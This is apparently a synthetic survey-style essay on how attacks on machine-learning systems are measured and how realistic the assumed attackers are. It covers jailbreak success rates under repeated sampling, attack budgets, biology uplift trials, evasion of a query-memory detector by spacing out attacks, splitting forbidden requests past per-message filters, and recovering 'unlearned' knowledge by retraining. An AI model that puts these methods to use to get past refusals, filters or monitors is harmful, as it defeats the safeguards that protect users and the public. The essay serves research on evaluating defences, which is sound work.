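Many-trial attacks also benefit more from a judge's mistakes. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly and independently labels 2% of the answers as harmful. With 60 answers per request, the attack will appear to succeed on 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%, of the requests. A single-trial attack with the same judge would appear to succeed on 2%. Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to correct for this and, where possible, to check by hand the answers counted as successes.

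Repeating a prompt helps an attacker only if the model's answers vary, which depends on a setting that controls how the model chooses each word. Many researchers have the target model always choose the most probable next word, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Public chatbots usually choose at random among several likely words, so a chatbot may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth time it receives the same prompt.

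Luo and Han (2026) measured this effect in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* by sending 100 harmful requests, with no jailbreak technique, to six models. They counted a request as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer. The table gives the results for three of the models and the average for all six.

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
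| 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 5% | 30% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% | 34% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% | 37% |

Vicuna, an older open-weight model, eventually answers almost everything, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changes. A jailbreak paper that reported an average success rate of 37% after 80 attempts on these models would have shown no benefit from its method.

Comparing an attack with the same number of plain requests shows how much the attack adds. TAP, which uses other language models to refine its prompts, had an average success rate of 45.5% with 80 attempts, about nine percentage points higher than plain requests. It raised the success rate from 11% to 36% against GPT-4o but lowered it from 98% to 75% against Vicuna.

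Luo and Han also show how much the definition of a success rate can matter. Some papers report the share of all attempts that succeed, while others report the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on every request, the success rate is 10% by the first method and 100% by the second. Luo and Han use the second, with a fixed total number of queries. An attack with ten variants and a budget of 80 queries can therefore try each variant eight times, and having more variants doesn't help unless they work better. The limit covers only queries to the target, however, so it leaves out the computing power that GCG and similar attacks use on other models.

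Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, set a limit of 512 answers from the target for each harmful request. They apply it to every attack except PAIR, which they test both with its usual small budget and with the full 512. They can also estimate results for smaller budgets without running the attacks again. If k of m recorded attempts on a request succeeded, the expected success rate for n attempts chosen at random from the record is

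1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, with 5 successes in 512 attempts, an attacker who makes 10 of those attempts has a 9.4% chance of including at least one success. The researchers average this over all the requests, so it allows for some being harder than others.

The calculation turns one long test into a curve of success rate against budget. Beyer and colleagues think papers should report such a curve, because most report only one point on it, usually the highest success rate their resources allowed. When they ran GCG for far fewer steps than usual, it still reached substantial success rates, so comparisons that always run it at its default length make it look less efficient than it is. A fair comparison fixes either the budget or the success rate, unless one attack is better on both.

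### Is a costly attack a real threat?

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not secure if someone can beat it with a day of computing on rented processors. Anyone can rent them, and at an assumed $3 an hour each, eight would cost $576 for the day, which a criminal gang or a state could easily afford.

Others value a defence that makes attacks more expensive, because most attackers will give up or choose an easier target. The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case relies on this deterrence, and Grosse and colleagues' argument for including cost in threat models supports this view.

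The second view rests on simple arithmetic. If each independent attempt takes an amount c of money or time and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average to get the first success. Cutting p from 5% to 0.2% raises the average from 20 attempts to 500. At one cent each, 500 attempts cost $5, which deters nobody. If each attempt takes an hour of a specialist's time, 500 attempts take about three months of full-time work.

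The company can also limit the number of attempts by banning suspicious accounts. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 4.7% and d at 10%, an attacker with one account has a 33% chance of succeeding, however patient they are. An attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 98% chance of succeeding with at least one. How much the ban protects therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account. It protects even less if the attacker can practise on a similar open-weight model and use the company's chatbot only at the end.

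Sharing attacks further weakens the case for deterrence. Limbach and colleagues note that when an attack works on many models or requests, the resources used to develop it are spread over all of them. High resource requirements deter most people only if each person has to meet them, and people who copy a published jailbreak don't.

The low number of current attacks is also weak evidence that the difficulty of attacking agents deters people. In his review of the Opus 4.5 card, thezvi suggests that agents are protected mainly because few people are trying hard to attack them. If agents begin to handle more money and private data, attacks will become more rewarding, and people who are deterred now may decide that an attack is worth the effort.

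Limbach and colleagues call the computing demands of Nasr and colleagues' attacks unrealistic, but they are mainly looking for a standard test that other researchers can use. An attack can need too much computing power for an academic laboratory to run it against every new defence and still be practical for someone with a single valuable target. Beyer and colleagues want larger sets of test requests, but they too accept that this would put more research out of academics' reach if attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request.

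If a defence can be broken with a day of rented computing, its developers cannot claim that it stops determined attackers. For a harm as serious as a biological weapon, one such attacker may be enough. The developers may still be able to claim that the defence reduces the number of successful attacks, which is useful against spam or petty fraud. To support that claim, they need evidence about the attackers as well as the defence. A red team's success rate does not show, for example, what a success is worth to attackers or whether they can share the method.

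### Skill as part of the budget

An attacker who knows which attack to try needs fewer attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured how much this knowledge helps. It used a fixed library of 30 known jailbreak methods and allowed up to five attempts per request, so only the order of the methods could change.

Trying the attack methods in order of past success broke GPT-5.2 on 36% of requests at the first attempt, 69% within three and 77% within five. When another language model chose the order to suit each request, the figures rose to 39%, 74% and 79%. The gain was much larger against a defence called Backtranslation, where the better order raised success by 19 percentage points at the first attempt but only 5 points within five attempts. Skill and attempts can partly substitute for each other, since choosing a poor method matters less to an attacker who can try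 several.

A limit on attempts doesn't fully describe an attacker's budget, because someone who knows which methods to try first can do more with the same number of attempts.

With biological misuse, the attacker's skill matters even after the model has given its answer. A person who gets accurate advice from a chatbot still has to carry out delicate work in a laboratory. The chatbot's answer may be useless to somebody who has never handled cells, and unnecessary for somebody who has done so for years. Researchers who study this risk often measure uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's chances. One way to express it is as a ratio:

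uplift = Pr[success with the model] / Pr[success without it].

Given the same tools, an attacker with more skill should succeed at least as often as one with less, but may get more or less uplift from the model. Experts may have lower uplift because they would have succeeded anyway, or higher uplift because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. A small uplift for novices therefore doesn't rule out a larger one for experts.

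### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is a randomised trial of uplift for novices. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a method for building viruses.

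In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but with so few successes it could easily have missed an effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with the models to 6 points higher. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's completion rate.

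The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five, with the largest difference in growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%). After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than 2.5-fold improvement.

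Small improvements can multiply over a sequence of tasks. If a project needed three independent tasks and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial's completion rates don't support an effect of that size, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

The trial is good evidence about the attacker it represents, a novice with limited time and a model from mid-2025. It gives reason to doubt that a high score on written biology questions translates directly into success in the laboratory. It doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained virologist, who would face different difficulties, or a group that pairs a novice with an expert. It also doesn't show how much later models would help, since they may give better advice and people have had more practice using models.

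### Novices and well-resourced groups in developers' assessments

Anthropic's system cards for its 2026 models assess different attackers separately. The CB-1 capability threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The CB-2 threshold concerns more capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert help, who want to make novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes.

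The trial by Hong and colleagues is mainly relevant to CB-1, although a novice without scientific training is a weaker attacker than a science graduate. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, where the team already has people who can do the laboratory work. A test for CB-2 would need to measure whether a model helps experts with problems they cannot solve themselves, and few people are qualified to take part in it or judge the results.

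The two thresholds differ in the attacker's goal as well as in skill and resources, since CB-2 concerns a novel weapon rather than a known one. A model below CB-2 could therefore still give a well-resourced team substantial help with a known weapon.

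## When the assumed attacker matches nobody real

The attackers in Anthropic's biological assessments resemble real people, such as science graduates and teams with expert help, but many published experiments assume an attacker unlike anyone real. This happens when researchers impose limits that any real attacker would ignore, or grant powers that nobody has.

A single experiment can give the attacker both more access and tighter limits than most real attackers have. The usual test of an image classifier lets the attacker see every weight in the model, which few real attackers can do. It also forbids changes to the picture that a person might notice, though most real attackers wouldn't mind if someone did.

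### Limits that nobody would respect

Gilmer and colleagues describe the usual test as a toy game in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small numerical limit. Many papers justify this limit by saying that the change should be imperceptible. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack under this rule and found no convincing example.

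They did find plausible attackers with other constraints. They distinguish five kinds of input that an attacker might be allowed to submit:

| Permitted input | What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given original, with no difference that a person could see | None found |
| Content-preserving change | The content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
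| Non-suspicious input | The appearance of a genuine input | A banned person disguising their face to pass cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | A required message or function | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing fans who put up with obvious cropping want the attacker to succeed. When somebody posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it, the viewers are neutral, but they don't compare the picture with an original either. A less noticeable change may help these attackers avoid detection for longer, but if it doesn't work, they can make a bigger one.

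Most of the scenarios that papers offered to justify limiting attackers to small changes do not support that limit. In one, a driver subtly alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A misreading could lead a person to review the photograph, so the driver would do better to use a spray that overexposes the plate, which would stop a person from reading it too. In another, an attacker wears glasses that fool face recognition at a guarded checkpoint. The attacker would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which might fool both the camera and the guard. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

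The numerical limit is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it usually counts as a large change because many pixels take new values.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to the image. Other researchers had tried many times to break it within its stated limit on those changes and failed. When Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker alter the background freely, provided that the digit stayed readable, the classifier had no resistance. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the model, and half of the successful attempts took six queries or fewer. Madry and colleagues had claimed nothing about such changes, so these results don't refute their claim, but it would be of little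 use to a company whose attackers could draw on the image.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with parts of the critique. He had helped introduce the small-change game as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to the paper, they seem not to have. Goodfellow still defends the work as basic research, and argues that developers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack based on how often they expect attackers.

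This trade-off can be calculated. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by c and lowers it on attacked inputs by a, and that a share q of all inputs come from attackers. If every error does equal harm, the defence is worth having when qa > (1 − q)c, which means that

q > c / (a + c).

For one image classifier in the paper, the defense broke even when 7.1% of inputs were attacks, because the gain under attack was about 13 times the loss on ordinary pictures. A spam filter may well face that share of attacks, but a car's camera probably doesn't. The calculation also assumes that attackers follow the rule that they can change each picture only slightly.

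Language-model research also places needless limits on the attacker. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that many chatbot tests allow the attacker only one message, although real users can hold a conversation. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks over several messages.

They also argue that anyone with a model's weights should normally be assumed able to retrain it, and that a little retraining is generally enough to break its safeguards. *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreaks, allows white-box attackers but excludes retraining, so it assumes an attacker who has the weights but does not use one of the easiest methods. Such a test can still help a developer who intends to keep the weights private and wants a demanding trial before release.

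### Powers that nobody has

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the opposite complaint, that researchers allow attackers too much and defenders too little. They examine a paper from a leading security conference to show how.

Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked a model for detecting hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open one particular record unnoticed. The attack computes extra record requests, chosen to disguise the target request without looking suspicious themselves. The attacker knows the detector's weights and all or part of the log of who opened which record.

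When the attacker knew the whole log, the attack achieved its goal for the target request 77% of the time and for the covering requests 100% of the time. With partial knowledge, the rates fell to 70% and 25% respectively. An attacker who needs both goals is limited by the 25% rate.

Even an attacker with partial knowledge is assumed to know a great deal. Eykholt and colleagues take partial knowledge to mean 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 of the 82,498 requests in an average week. They cite a survey in which doctors saw an average of 20 patients a day, so a doctor working all seven days would see about 140. The doctor may know of more requests than that, because they may open several records for one patient and know about some of their colleagues' requests. But the number would have to be about 177 times as large to reach 24,700.

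Learning the detector's weights is no easier. Xu and colleagues justified assuming that the attacker knows them by noting that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers. But a nurse has no obvious way to query the hospital's detector, and asking for access would look odd. IT staff might have both the log and the model, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that they could bypass the detector. The experiment still shows what could happen if a hospital's logs and model leaked, which is a reason to protect them, but it's weak evidence that nurses can do this today.

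Another generous assumption is that attackers can query a model without limit or monitoring. Eykholt and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters on a small, adversarially trained image classifier. They used the Square attack, which makes random changes to an image and uses only the model's outputs. It succeeded on all 100 test images, after an average of 72 queries each.

Eykholt and colleagues then added Blacklight, a detector that stores recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar. The attack succeeded on only 13 of the 100 pictures before the alarm went off. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of ordinary pictures between attack rounds, it succeeded on 23. They report that with longer gaps it almost always succeeded, because Blacklight stored only the last 50 queries.

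Watching for repeated queries stops an attacker who doesn't know that the system remembers past queries, and mostly slows down one who does. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should assume that the attacker knows. The company could easily change how long the memory lasts, as it would change a key, but an attacker could get round this by waiting longer than any plausible setting. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who underestimates the length of the memory will be detected. The defence is more useful if the company uses the delay to investigate.

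An alarm is also useful only if it rarely goes off for honest users. Blacklight raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary inputs, the largest with 117,577 photographs of landmarks. However, these were research datasets, and real users might upload the same popular picture thousands of times, which could set off the alarm.

### What companies let outsiders reach

The hospital case is only one example, and a critic could have chosen an unusually weak paper. Grosse and colleagues surveyed people across industry to look for the same mismatch. They recruited the 271 respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, professional chat groups and direct messages. In an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, each respondent described one AI project, including whether outsiders could reach its training data, weights, inputs and outputs. The researchers then compared the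 answers with what published attacks require.

An attacker who uses a model's weights to alter an input needs access to both the weights and the input. Only 4.1% of respondents said outsiders had both. The share rose to 34.6% for attacks that don't require the weights. Many published attacks of this kind rely on repeated queries, so the researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares the answers with 11 published attacks.

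| Queries allowed to outsiders | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most attacks need a number of queries in a range that few companies use as their limit. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever a company allows more. Counting those cases, such an attack would fit about 24% of the projects. Reducing it to 100 queries would add only about five percentage points, and reducing it to a handful might add another 15.

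Poisoning, in which the attacker plants bad examples in the training data, showed a similar mismatch. In most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, but only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could reach their training data directly. Many took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker might plant something, but the public share was typically either small or large. Even where it is large, one attacker is unlikely to control all of it.

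The respondents were volunteers, and their answers describe what they believed about their own systems. Grosse and colleagues also grouped clients with employees rather than outsiders, so the 4.1% leaves out customers and staff with a reason to attack. The researchers did not share the questionnaire with people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so we can infer little from their figures about public chatbots, which let almost anyone send messages.

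### What real attackers have done

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, looked at what some attackers actually did, rather than what their access would let them do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes it as a collaboration between industry and academia that could not identify anyone using gradients to craft a real attack.

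Part of the evidence came from a deployed detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the study found small traces of inputs designed to mislead the detector, but none used an attack from the research literature. The attackers had instead blurred or cropped images and misspelt words. The paper also looked at spam detection at Facebook, where the model that examines content comes after a long series of other defences against automated accounts and improper access.

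Eykholt and colleagues add four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, only one of which was carried out by criminals. In that case, in 2018, two fraudsters got past a face recognition system in China. They used a deepfake app to turn photographs into lifelike videos, then fed these to the system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices. Their method was closer to trial and error than to the attacks in machine-learning papers.

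Security researchers carried out the other three. One group found that Clearview AI, a face recognition company, had left source code and passwords on a badly configured server, from which an attacker could have downloaded model information. Another found that the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails, and used those scores to train a copy that it could attack with white-box methods. A third, at Kaspersky, used the outputs of the company's own malware detector to train a copy of it. These cases show that attackers can sometimes get access that seems unrealistic, usually because of an ordinary security mistake or a service that allows unlimited queries.

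Papers from 2025 and 2026 still repeat the claim about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally cannot query, and uses it to support its own lightweight approach. It cites the 2023 paper for the lack of real cases rather than doing a new count. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, and suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best ones.

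A weakness found with gradients can still be exploited by an attacker who has none. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues on an ordinary classifier, a gradient attack took about 7 queries on average, while the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, took about 63. Both succeeded every time.

The documented cases all predate 2024, so they cannot show how newer AI tools have changed attackers' skill. Experiments show that software can now replace some of that skill. A standard gradient attack needs one function call in a free toolbox. In the 2025 retest of twelve defences, a language model wrote and revised prompt injections without access to the target's weights, and often succeeded. So an attacker today may need much less mathematics than one in 2018 did. These findings don't show how many criminals use such tools, and the trial with 153 biology novices showed that having a capable tool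 doesn't guarantee success.

### The case for assuming the worst anyway

Researchers who assume a very powerful attacker can reply that this is the cautious choice. Let R be the set of real attackers and S the set that the researchers assume. If S contains everyone in R, then

max over a in R of Pr[a succeeds] ≤ max over a in S of Pr[a succeeds],

so a limit that holds for the assumed attackers also holds for the real ones. This argument is correct, but it depends on S containing R. An attacker who has the weights and may make only invisible changes doesn't include a vandal who has no weights and a tin of paint. Adding powers to an attacker with needless limits therefore doesn't make a test cautious. The researchers have to remove the limits as well.

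Another part of the reply is that a rare attack may become common. Attackers choose whatever is cheapest, so their current methods partly reflect current defences. Suppose that blurring a phishing page costs $1 and works 10% of the time, while a gradient attack costs $200 and works 90% of the time. Blurring then costs $10 per success and the gradient attack about $222, so attackers use blurring. If a better detector cuts blurring's success rate to 0.2%, its cost rises to $500 per success, and attackers have reason to switch to the gradient attack. A company that tested the new detector only on blurred pages would be unprepared for that switch.

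Attackers don't publish their methods, so investigators study the attacks they notice, and clumsy ones are probably overrepresented. Investigators are especially unlikely to notice a successful attack that relies on a change designed to be invisible. The absence of known gradient attacks is therefore some evidence that they are uncommon, but how strong depends on how well anyone could have detected them.

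These are good reasons to test against strong attackers, but weaker reasons to reject every defence that fails. Eykholt and colleagues believe that reviewers now reject promising defences because they suspect some future attack might work. They counted 21 papers presenting these attacks at two major security conferences in 2023, and only 4 presenting defences. The count doesn't show why. There may have been few good defences to publish, and so many earlier ones had been broken that reviewers had reason to be suspicious. But a defence that stops only attackers with limited access can still be useful, as long as its developers state that limit.

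### Does training against unrealistic attacks help?

Training a model to resist unrealistic attacks might still make it safer. That would be useful because unrealistic attacks are often much easier to generate. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on three tasks. The paper defines a realistic attack as one whose results could exist in the real world, such as a malware file that still runs.

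For text classification, the unrealistic attack swapped characters, creating obvious misspellings, while the realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms. For botnet detection, which looks for network traffic from hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack changed the numbers describing the traffic in ways real traffic could not match. For malware detection, the realistic attack edited actual Windows programs and ran them in isolation to check that they still worked. This took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for the fastest unrealistic attack.

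The table shows how often each model correctly classified inputs altered by realistic attacks. The text attack was PWWS, a synonym-substitution attack that none of the models had seen in training.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Offensive tweets | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| News articles | 32% | 40% | 46% |
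| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

For text, training on the misspellings gave between about a third and just over half of the improvement from realistic training. Unrealistic training worked perfectly for botnets, including on two other botnet datasets, but did almost nothing for malware. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help further for text or malware.

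To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks moved an input in the space of numbers that the model uses. If δ₁ is the change made by an unrealistic attack and δ₂ the change made by a realistic one, their cosine similarity is

(δ₁ · δ₂) / (|δ₁| |δ₂|),

which is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged about 0.9 or higher for text and botnets but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also moved its inputs much further. In the botnet case, both attacks mainly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent through a particular port, so a model that learned to resist one attack also resisted the other.

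Training examples had to resemble the attacks that the model would later face, and obeying real-world constraints did not guarantee this. One attack on the malware detector produced only examples that satisfied every constraint the researchers had written down, yet training on them slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Training on the unrealistic botnet examples worked, although none of them satisfied the full set of constraints for their task.

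The realistic attacks in this study were academic programs that nobody had seen criminals use. The perfect botnet scores also deserve some suspicion, because the test attack relied heavily on two features and an attacker who knew about the extra training might have tried others. Still, developers can use the study's approach as a practical check. They can generate a small number of realistic attacks, however slowly, and see whether training on unrealistic attacks, which are faster to generate, helps against them. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if this training brings no improvement at a small scale, more of it won't help.

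### From models to systems, and from precise harms to vague ones

As research moved to language models, both errors became harder to spot. Rando and colleagues describe how the assumed attacker has grown stronger. Work on image classifiers assumed that even a white-box attacker could not change the model, because anyone who could retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate. Researchers who try to make language models resist retraining, or to remove dangerous knowledge from them, now assume an attacker who can change both the input and the weights. Rando and colleagues call the threat models for removing knowledge overly strong, but this attacker is realistic for an open-weight model.

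The harm being tested for has become vaguer too. If an experiment only measures whether a chatbot said something "harmful", it is hard to tell who would want the answer or what they would do with it, and so whether any real person would make the attack. Wang and colleagues therefore want red teams to test against the safety rules of a particular product. A model that helps novelists, for example, may need to describe crimes that a maths tutor for children should not discuss. They acknowledge that a developer's rules may be too lax to cover some harms to society, so they also ask red teams to look for failures outside the rules.

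Wang and colleagues distinguish between a model, the product built on it, and the system in which people use the product, which includes monitoring and staff. A company monitoring the whole system may notice an attacker's suspicious requests, ban the account and block the jailbreak, so a realistic attack on a closed model should use only a limited number of queries. Whether an agent's action is safe also depends on the context. Saving a sensitive picture may be safe, while emailing it to the wrong person is not.

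The system can also give attackers new opportunities. An attacker can split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions, which a filter that reads one message at a time may miss. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring whole conversations and patterns of use, and then having red teams try to get past the monitoring.

Rando and colleagues see a danger in relying on systems this complicated. Outsiders can't easily tell which safeguards are active, and companies often change them without announcement. A failed attack might mean that the model was robust, or that a hidden filter happened to catch that wording. As a partial solution, Wang and colleagues suggest testing each safeguard separately as well as in the full system, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one until the strong one fails.

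### What makes an adversary realistic

Researchers can support an assumed attacker with four kinds of evidence: incidents, incentives, demonstrated access and cost. The table applies them to attackers from this section.

| Assumed attacker | Incidents | Incentive | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate who crops a paid stream | Common | An audience that won't pay | Can upload any video | Simple editing |
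| Doctor who hides a record request using the detector's weights and 30% of the log | None cited | One patient's private record | Sees under 1% of the log entries needed | Help from IT staff, who could bypass the detector |
| Vandal who alters a stop sign invisibly | People knock signs over instead | Causing a crash | Can touch the sign | More expertise than covering the sign |
| User who retrains an open-weight model | Researchers have shown that it works | Answers that the model would refuse | Anyone can download the weights | A little retraining |

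Incidents are the most direct evidence, but they only cover attacks that somebody noticed, and they provide little information about systems too new to have been attacked. Where incidents are lacking, a researcher can consider incentives by asking what the attacker gains and whether an easier method would give them the same thing. This was enough to rule out the subtly altered licence plate as a realistic threat.

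Access is often the easiest assumption to check. Before assuming that a nurse has a detector's weights, researchers could ask a hospital who has them. If they can't find out, they can run the experiment at several levels of access, as Xu and colleagues did with the log, and report how quickly the attack becomes less effective as access is reduced. The cost of an attack changes over time, since one that needed a specialist last year may need only a free program now.

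The testers will usually still differ from the attacker they represent. Wang and colleagues ask red teams to report differences in skill, resources, motivation and surroundings, and to allow for a larger gap when they replace a dangerous task with a safe one.

Gilmer and colleagues give an example of a well-chosen attacker from work on spam. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling the words that filters looked for, and designed a filter that could handle these misspellings. The filter could still make mistakes in the worst case, but it addressed an attack that spammers were already using against real email systems.

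## Experiments in which nobody is attacking

The designers of that spam filter had watched spammers and knew whom they had to stop. In other experiments, researchers present a result as evidence that a safeguard protects, although nothing in the experiment tried to defeat it. The measurements may be accurate, but they mostly describe accidental failures.

An adversary can be missing in four ways:

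| What the experiment uses | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of old attacks | Last year's jailbreaks, sent to a new filter | The filter stops those jailbreaks |
| Ordinary users only | Direct questions about a topic that the model should have forgotten | People who simply ask seldom get an answer |
| A model with no reason to hide anything | A deception detector, run on a model that is not trying to deceive | The detector works on models like that one |
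| An attacker barred from a step that is open in practice | Someone who has the weights but may only retrain them | The safeguard resists retraining |

Before they were retested, jailbreak and prompt-injection defences had near-perfect scores, many of which came from tests against old attacks. Deception detectors have a different problem. A detector may recognise false statements from a model that researchers told to make them, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model with its own reasons to deceive.

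Tests with only ordinary users have produced misleading results in research on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. So have tests that forbid the attacker a step that a real attacker could take.

### Scoring unlearning with ordinary questions

Language models are trained on text, some of which would help people make weapons. Refusal training teaches a model not to share this knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the model and a jailbreak can still extract it. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak could not extract it.

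Researchers often score unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its 1,273 biology questions have four options each, so guessing gives about 25%. A successful method should reduce the model's score to about that level without lowering its score on a general knowledge test. Nobody in this test tries to extract the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) matches tests of unlearning to threat models and lists direct questions under "regular usage". Such questions measure how often a model reveals the information to people who are not trying to extract it.

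Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on a model that scored 64.4% on the biology questions. RMU, a leading method at the time, disrupts the model's internal states when it reads about hazardous topics, while NPO is a general-purpose method. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the model to refuse questions on those topics. The table gives each model's score on the biology questions before and after three attempts to recover the knowledge.

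| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Searching for text to add to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Retraining on ten examples without the hazardous knowledge | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Changing the model's internal states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The scores on ordinary questions, in the first row, don't show whether a model has lost knowledge or become unwilling to use it. Refusal training lowered the score slightly more than either unlearning method did, though nobody claims that it deletes knowledge.

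After RMU, the model appeared to keep only about 12% of its original lead over guessing, but the most successful attempt to recover the knowledge restored all of that lead. Ten examples that exclude the hazardous material cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about it, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. NPO resisted better, but it lowered the general knowledge score by six percentage points, while RMU lowered it by one. Retraining on 1,000 examples that excluded the hazardous knowledge fully restored the biology scores of all three models.

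The partial recoveries are harder to interpret than the full ones, because it is possible to score fairly well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. A model whose score rises from 30% to 46% may have recovered some knowledge or only become better at taking tests.

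One can also object that the attempts were an unfair test of RMU. Its developers assumed an attacker with black-box access, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacker had more than that, including the weights. Their results therefore do not show that a chatbot's users could recover the knowledge by themselves, but they do count against any claim that the knowledge is gone, because that is a claim about the weights. Users with only black-box access might still recover it with help, since someone with a copy of the weights could search for a text that works and publish it for others to paste into their prompts.

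### Finding out whether the knowledge is still there

Retraining can also make a model seem to have kept knowledge that it had lost. If researchers retrain it on the facts it was supposed to forget and it then answers correctly, they may have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem, based on an exact definition of removal.

Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from general knowledge, θ the model's original weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

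I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much someone could learn about Y by examining the weights. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the resulting weights should give no hint whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether any information remains:

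1. They collect facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest.

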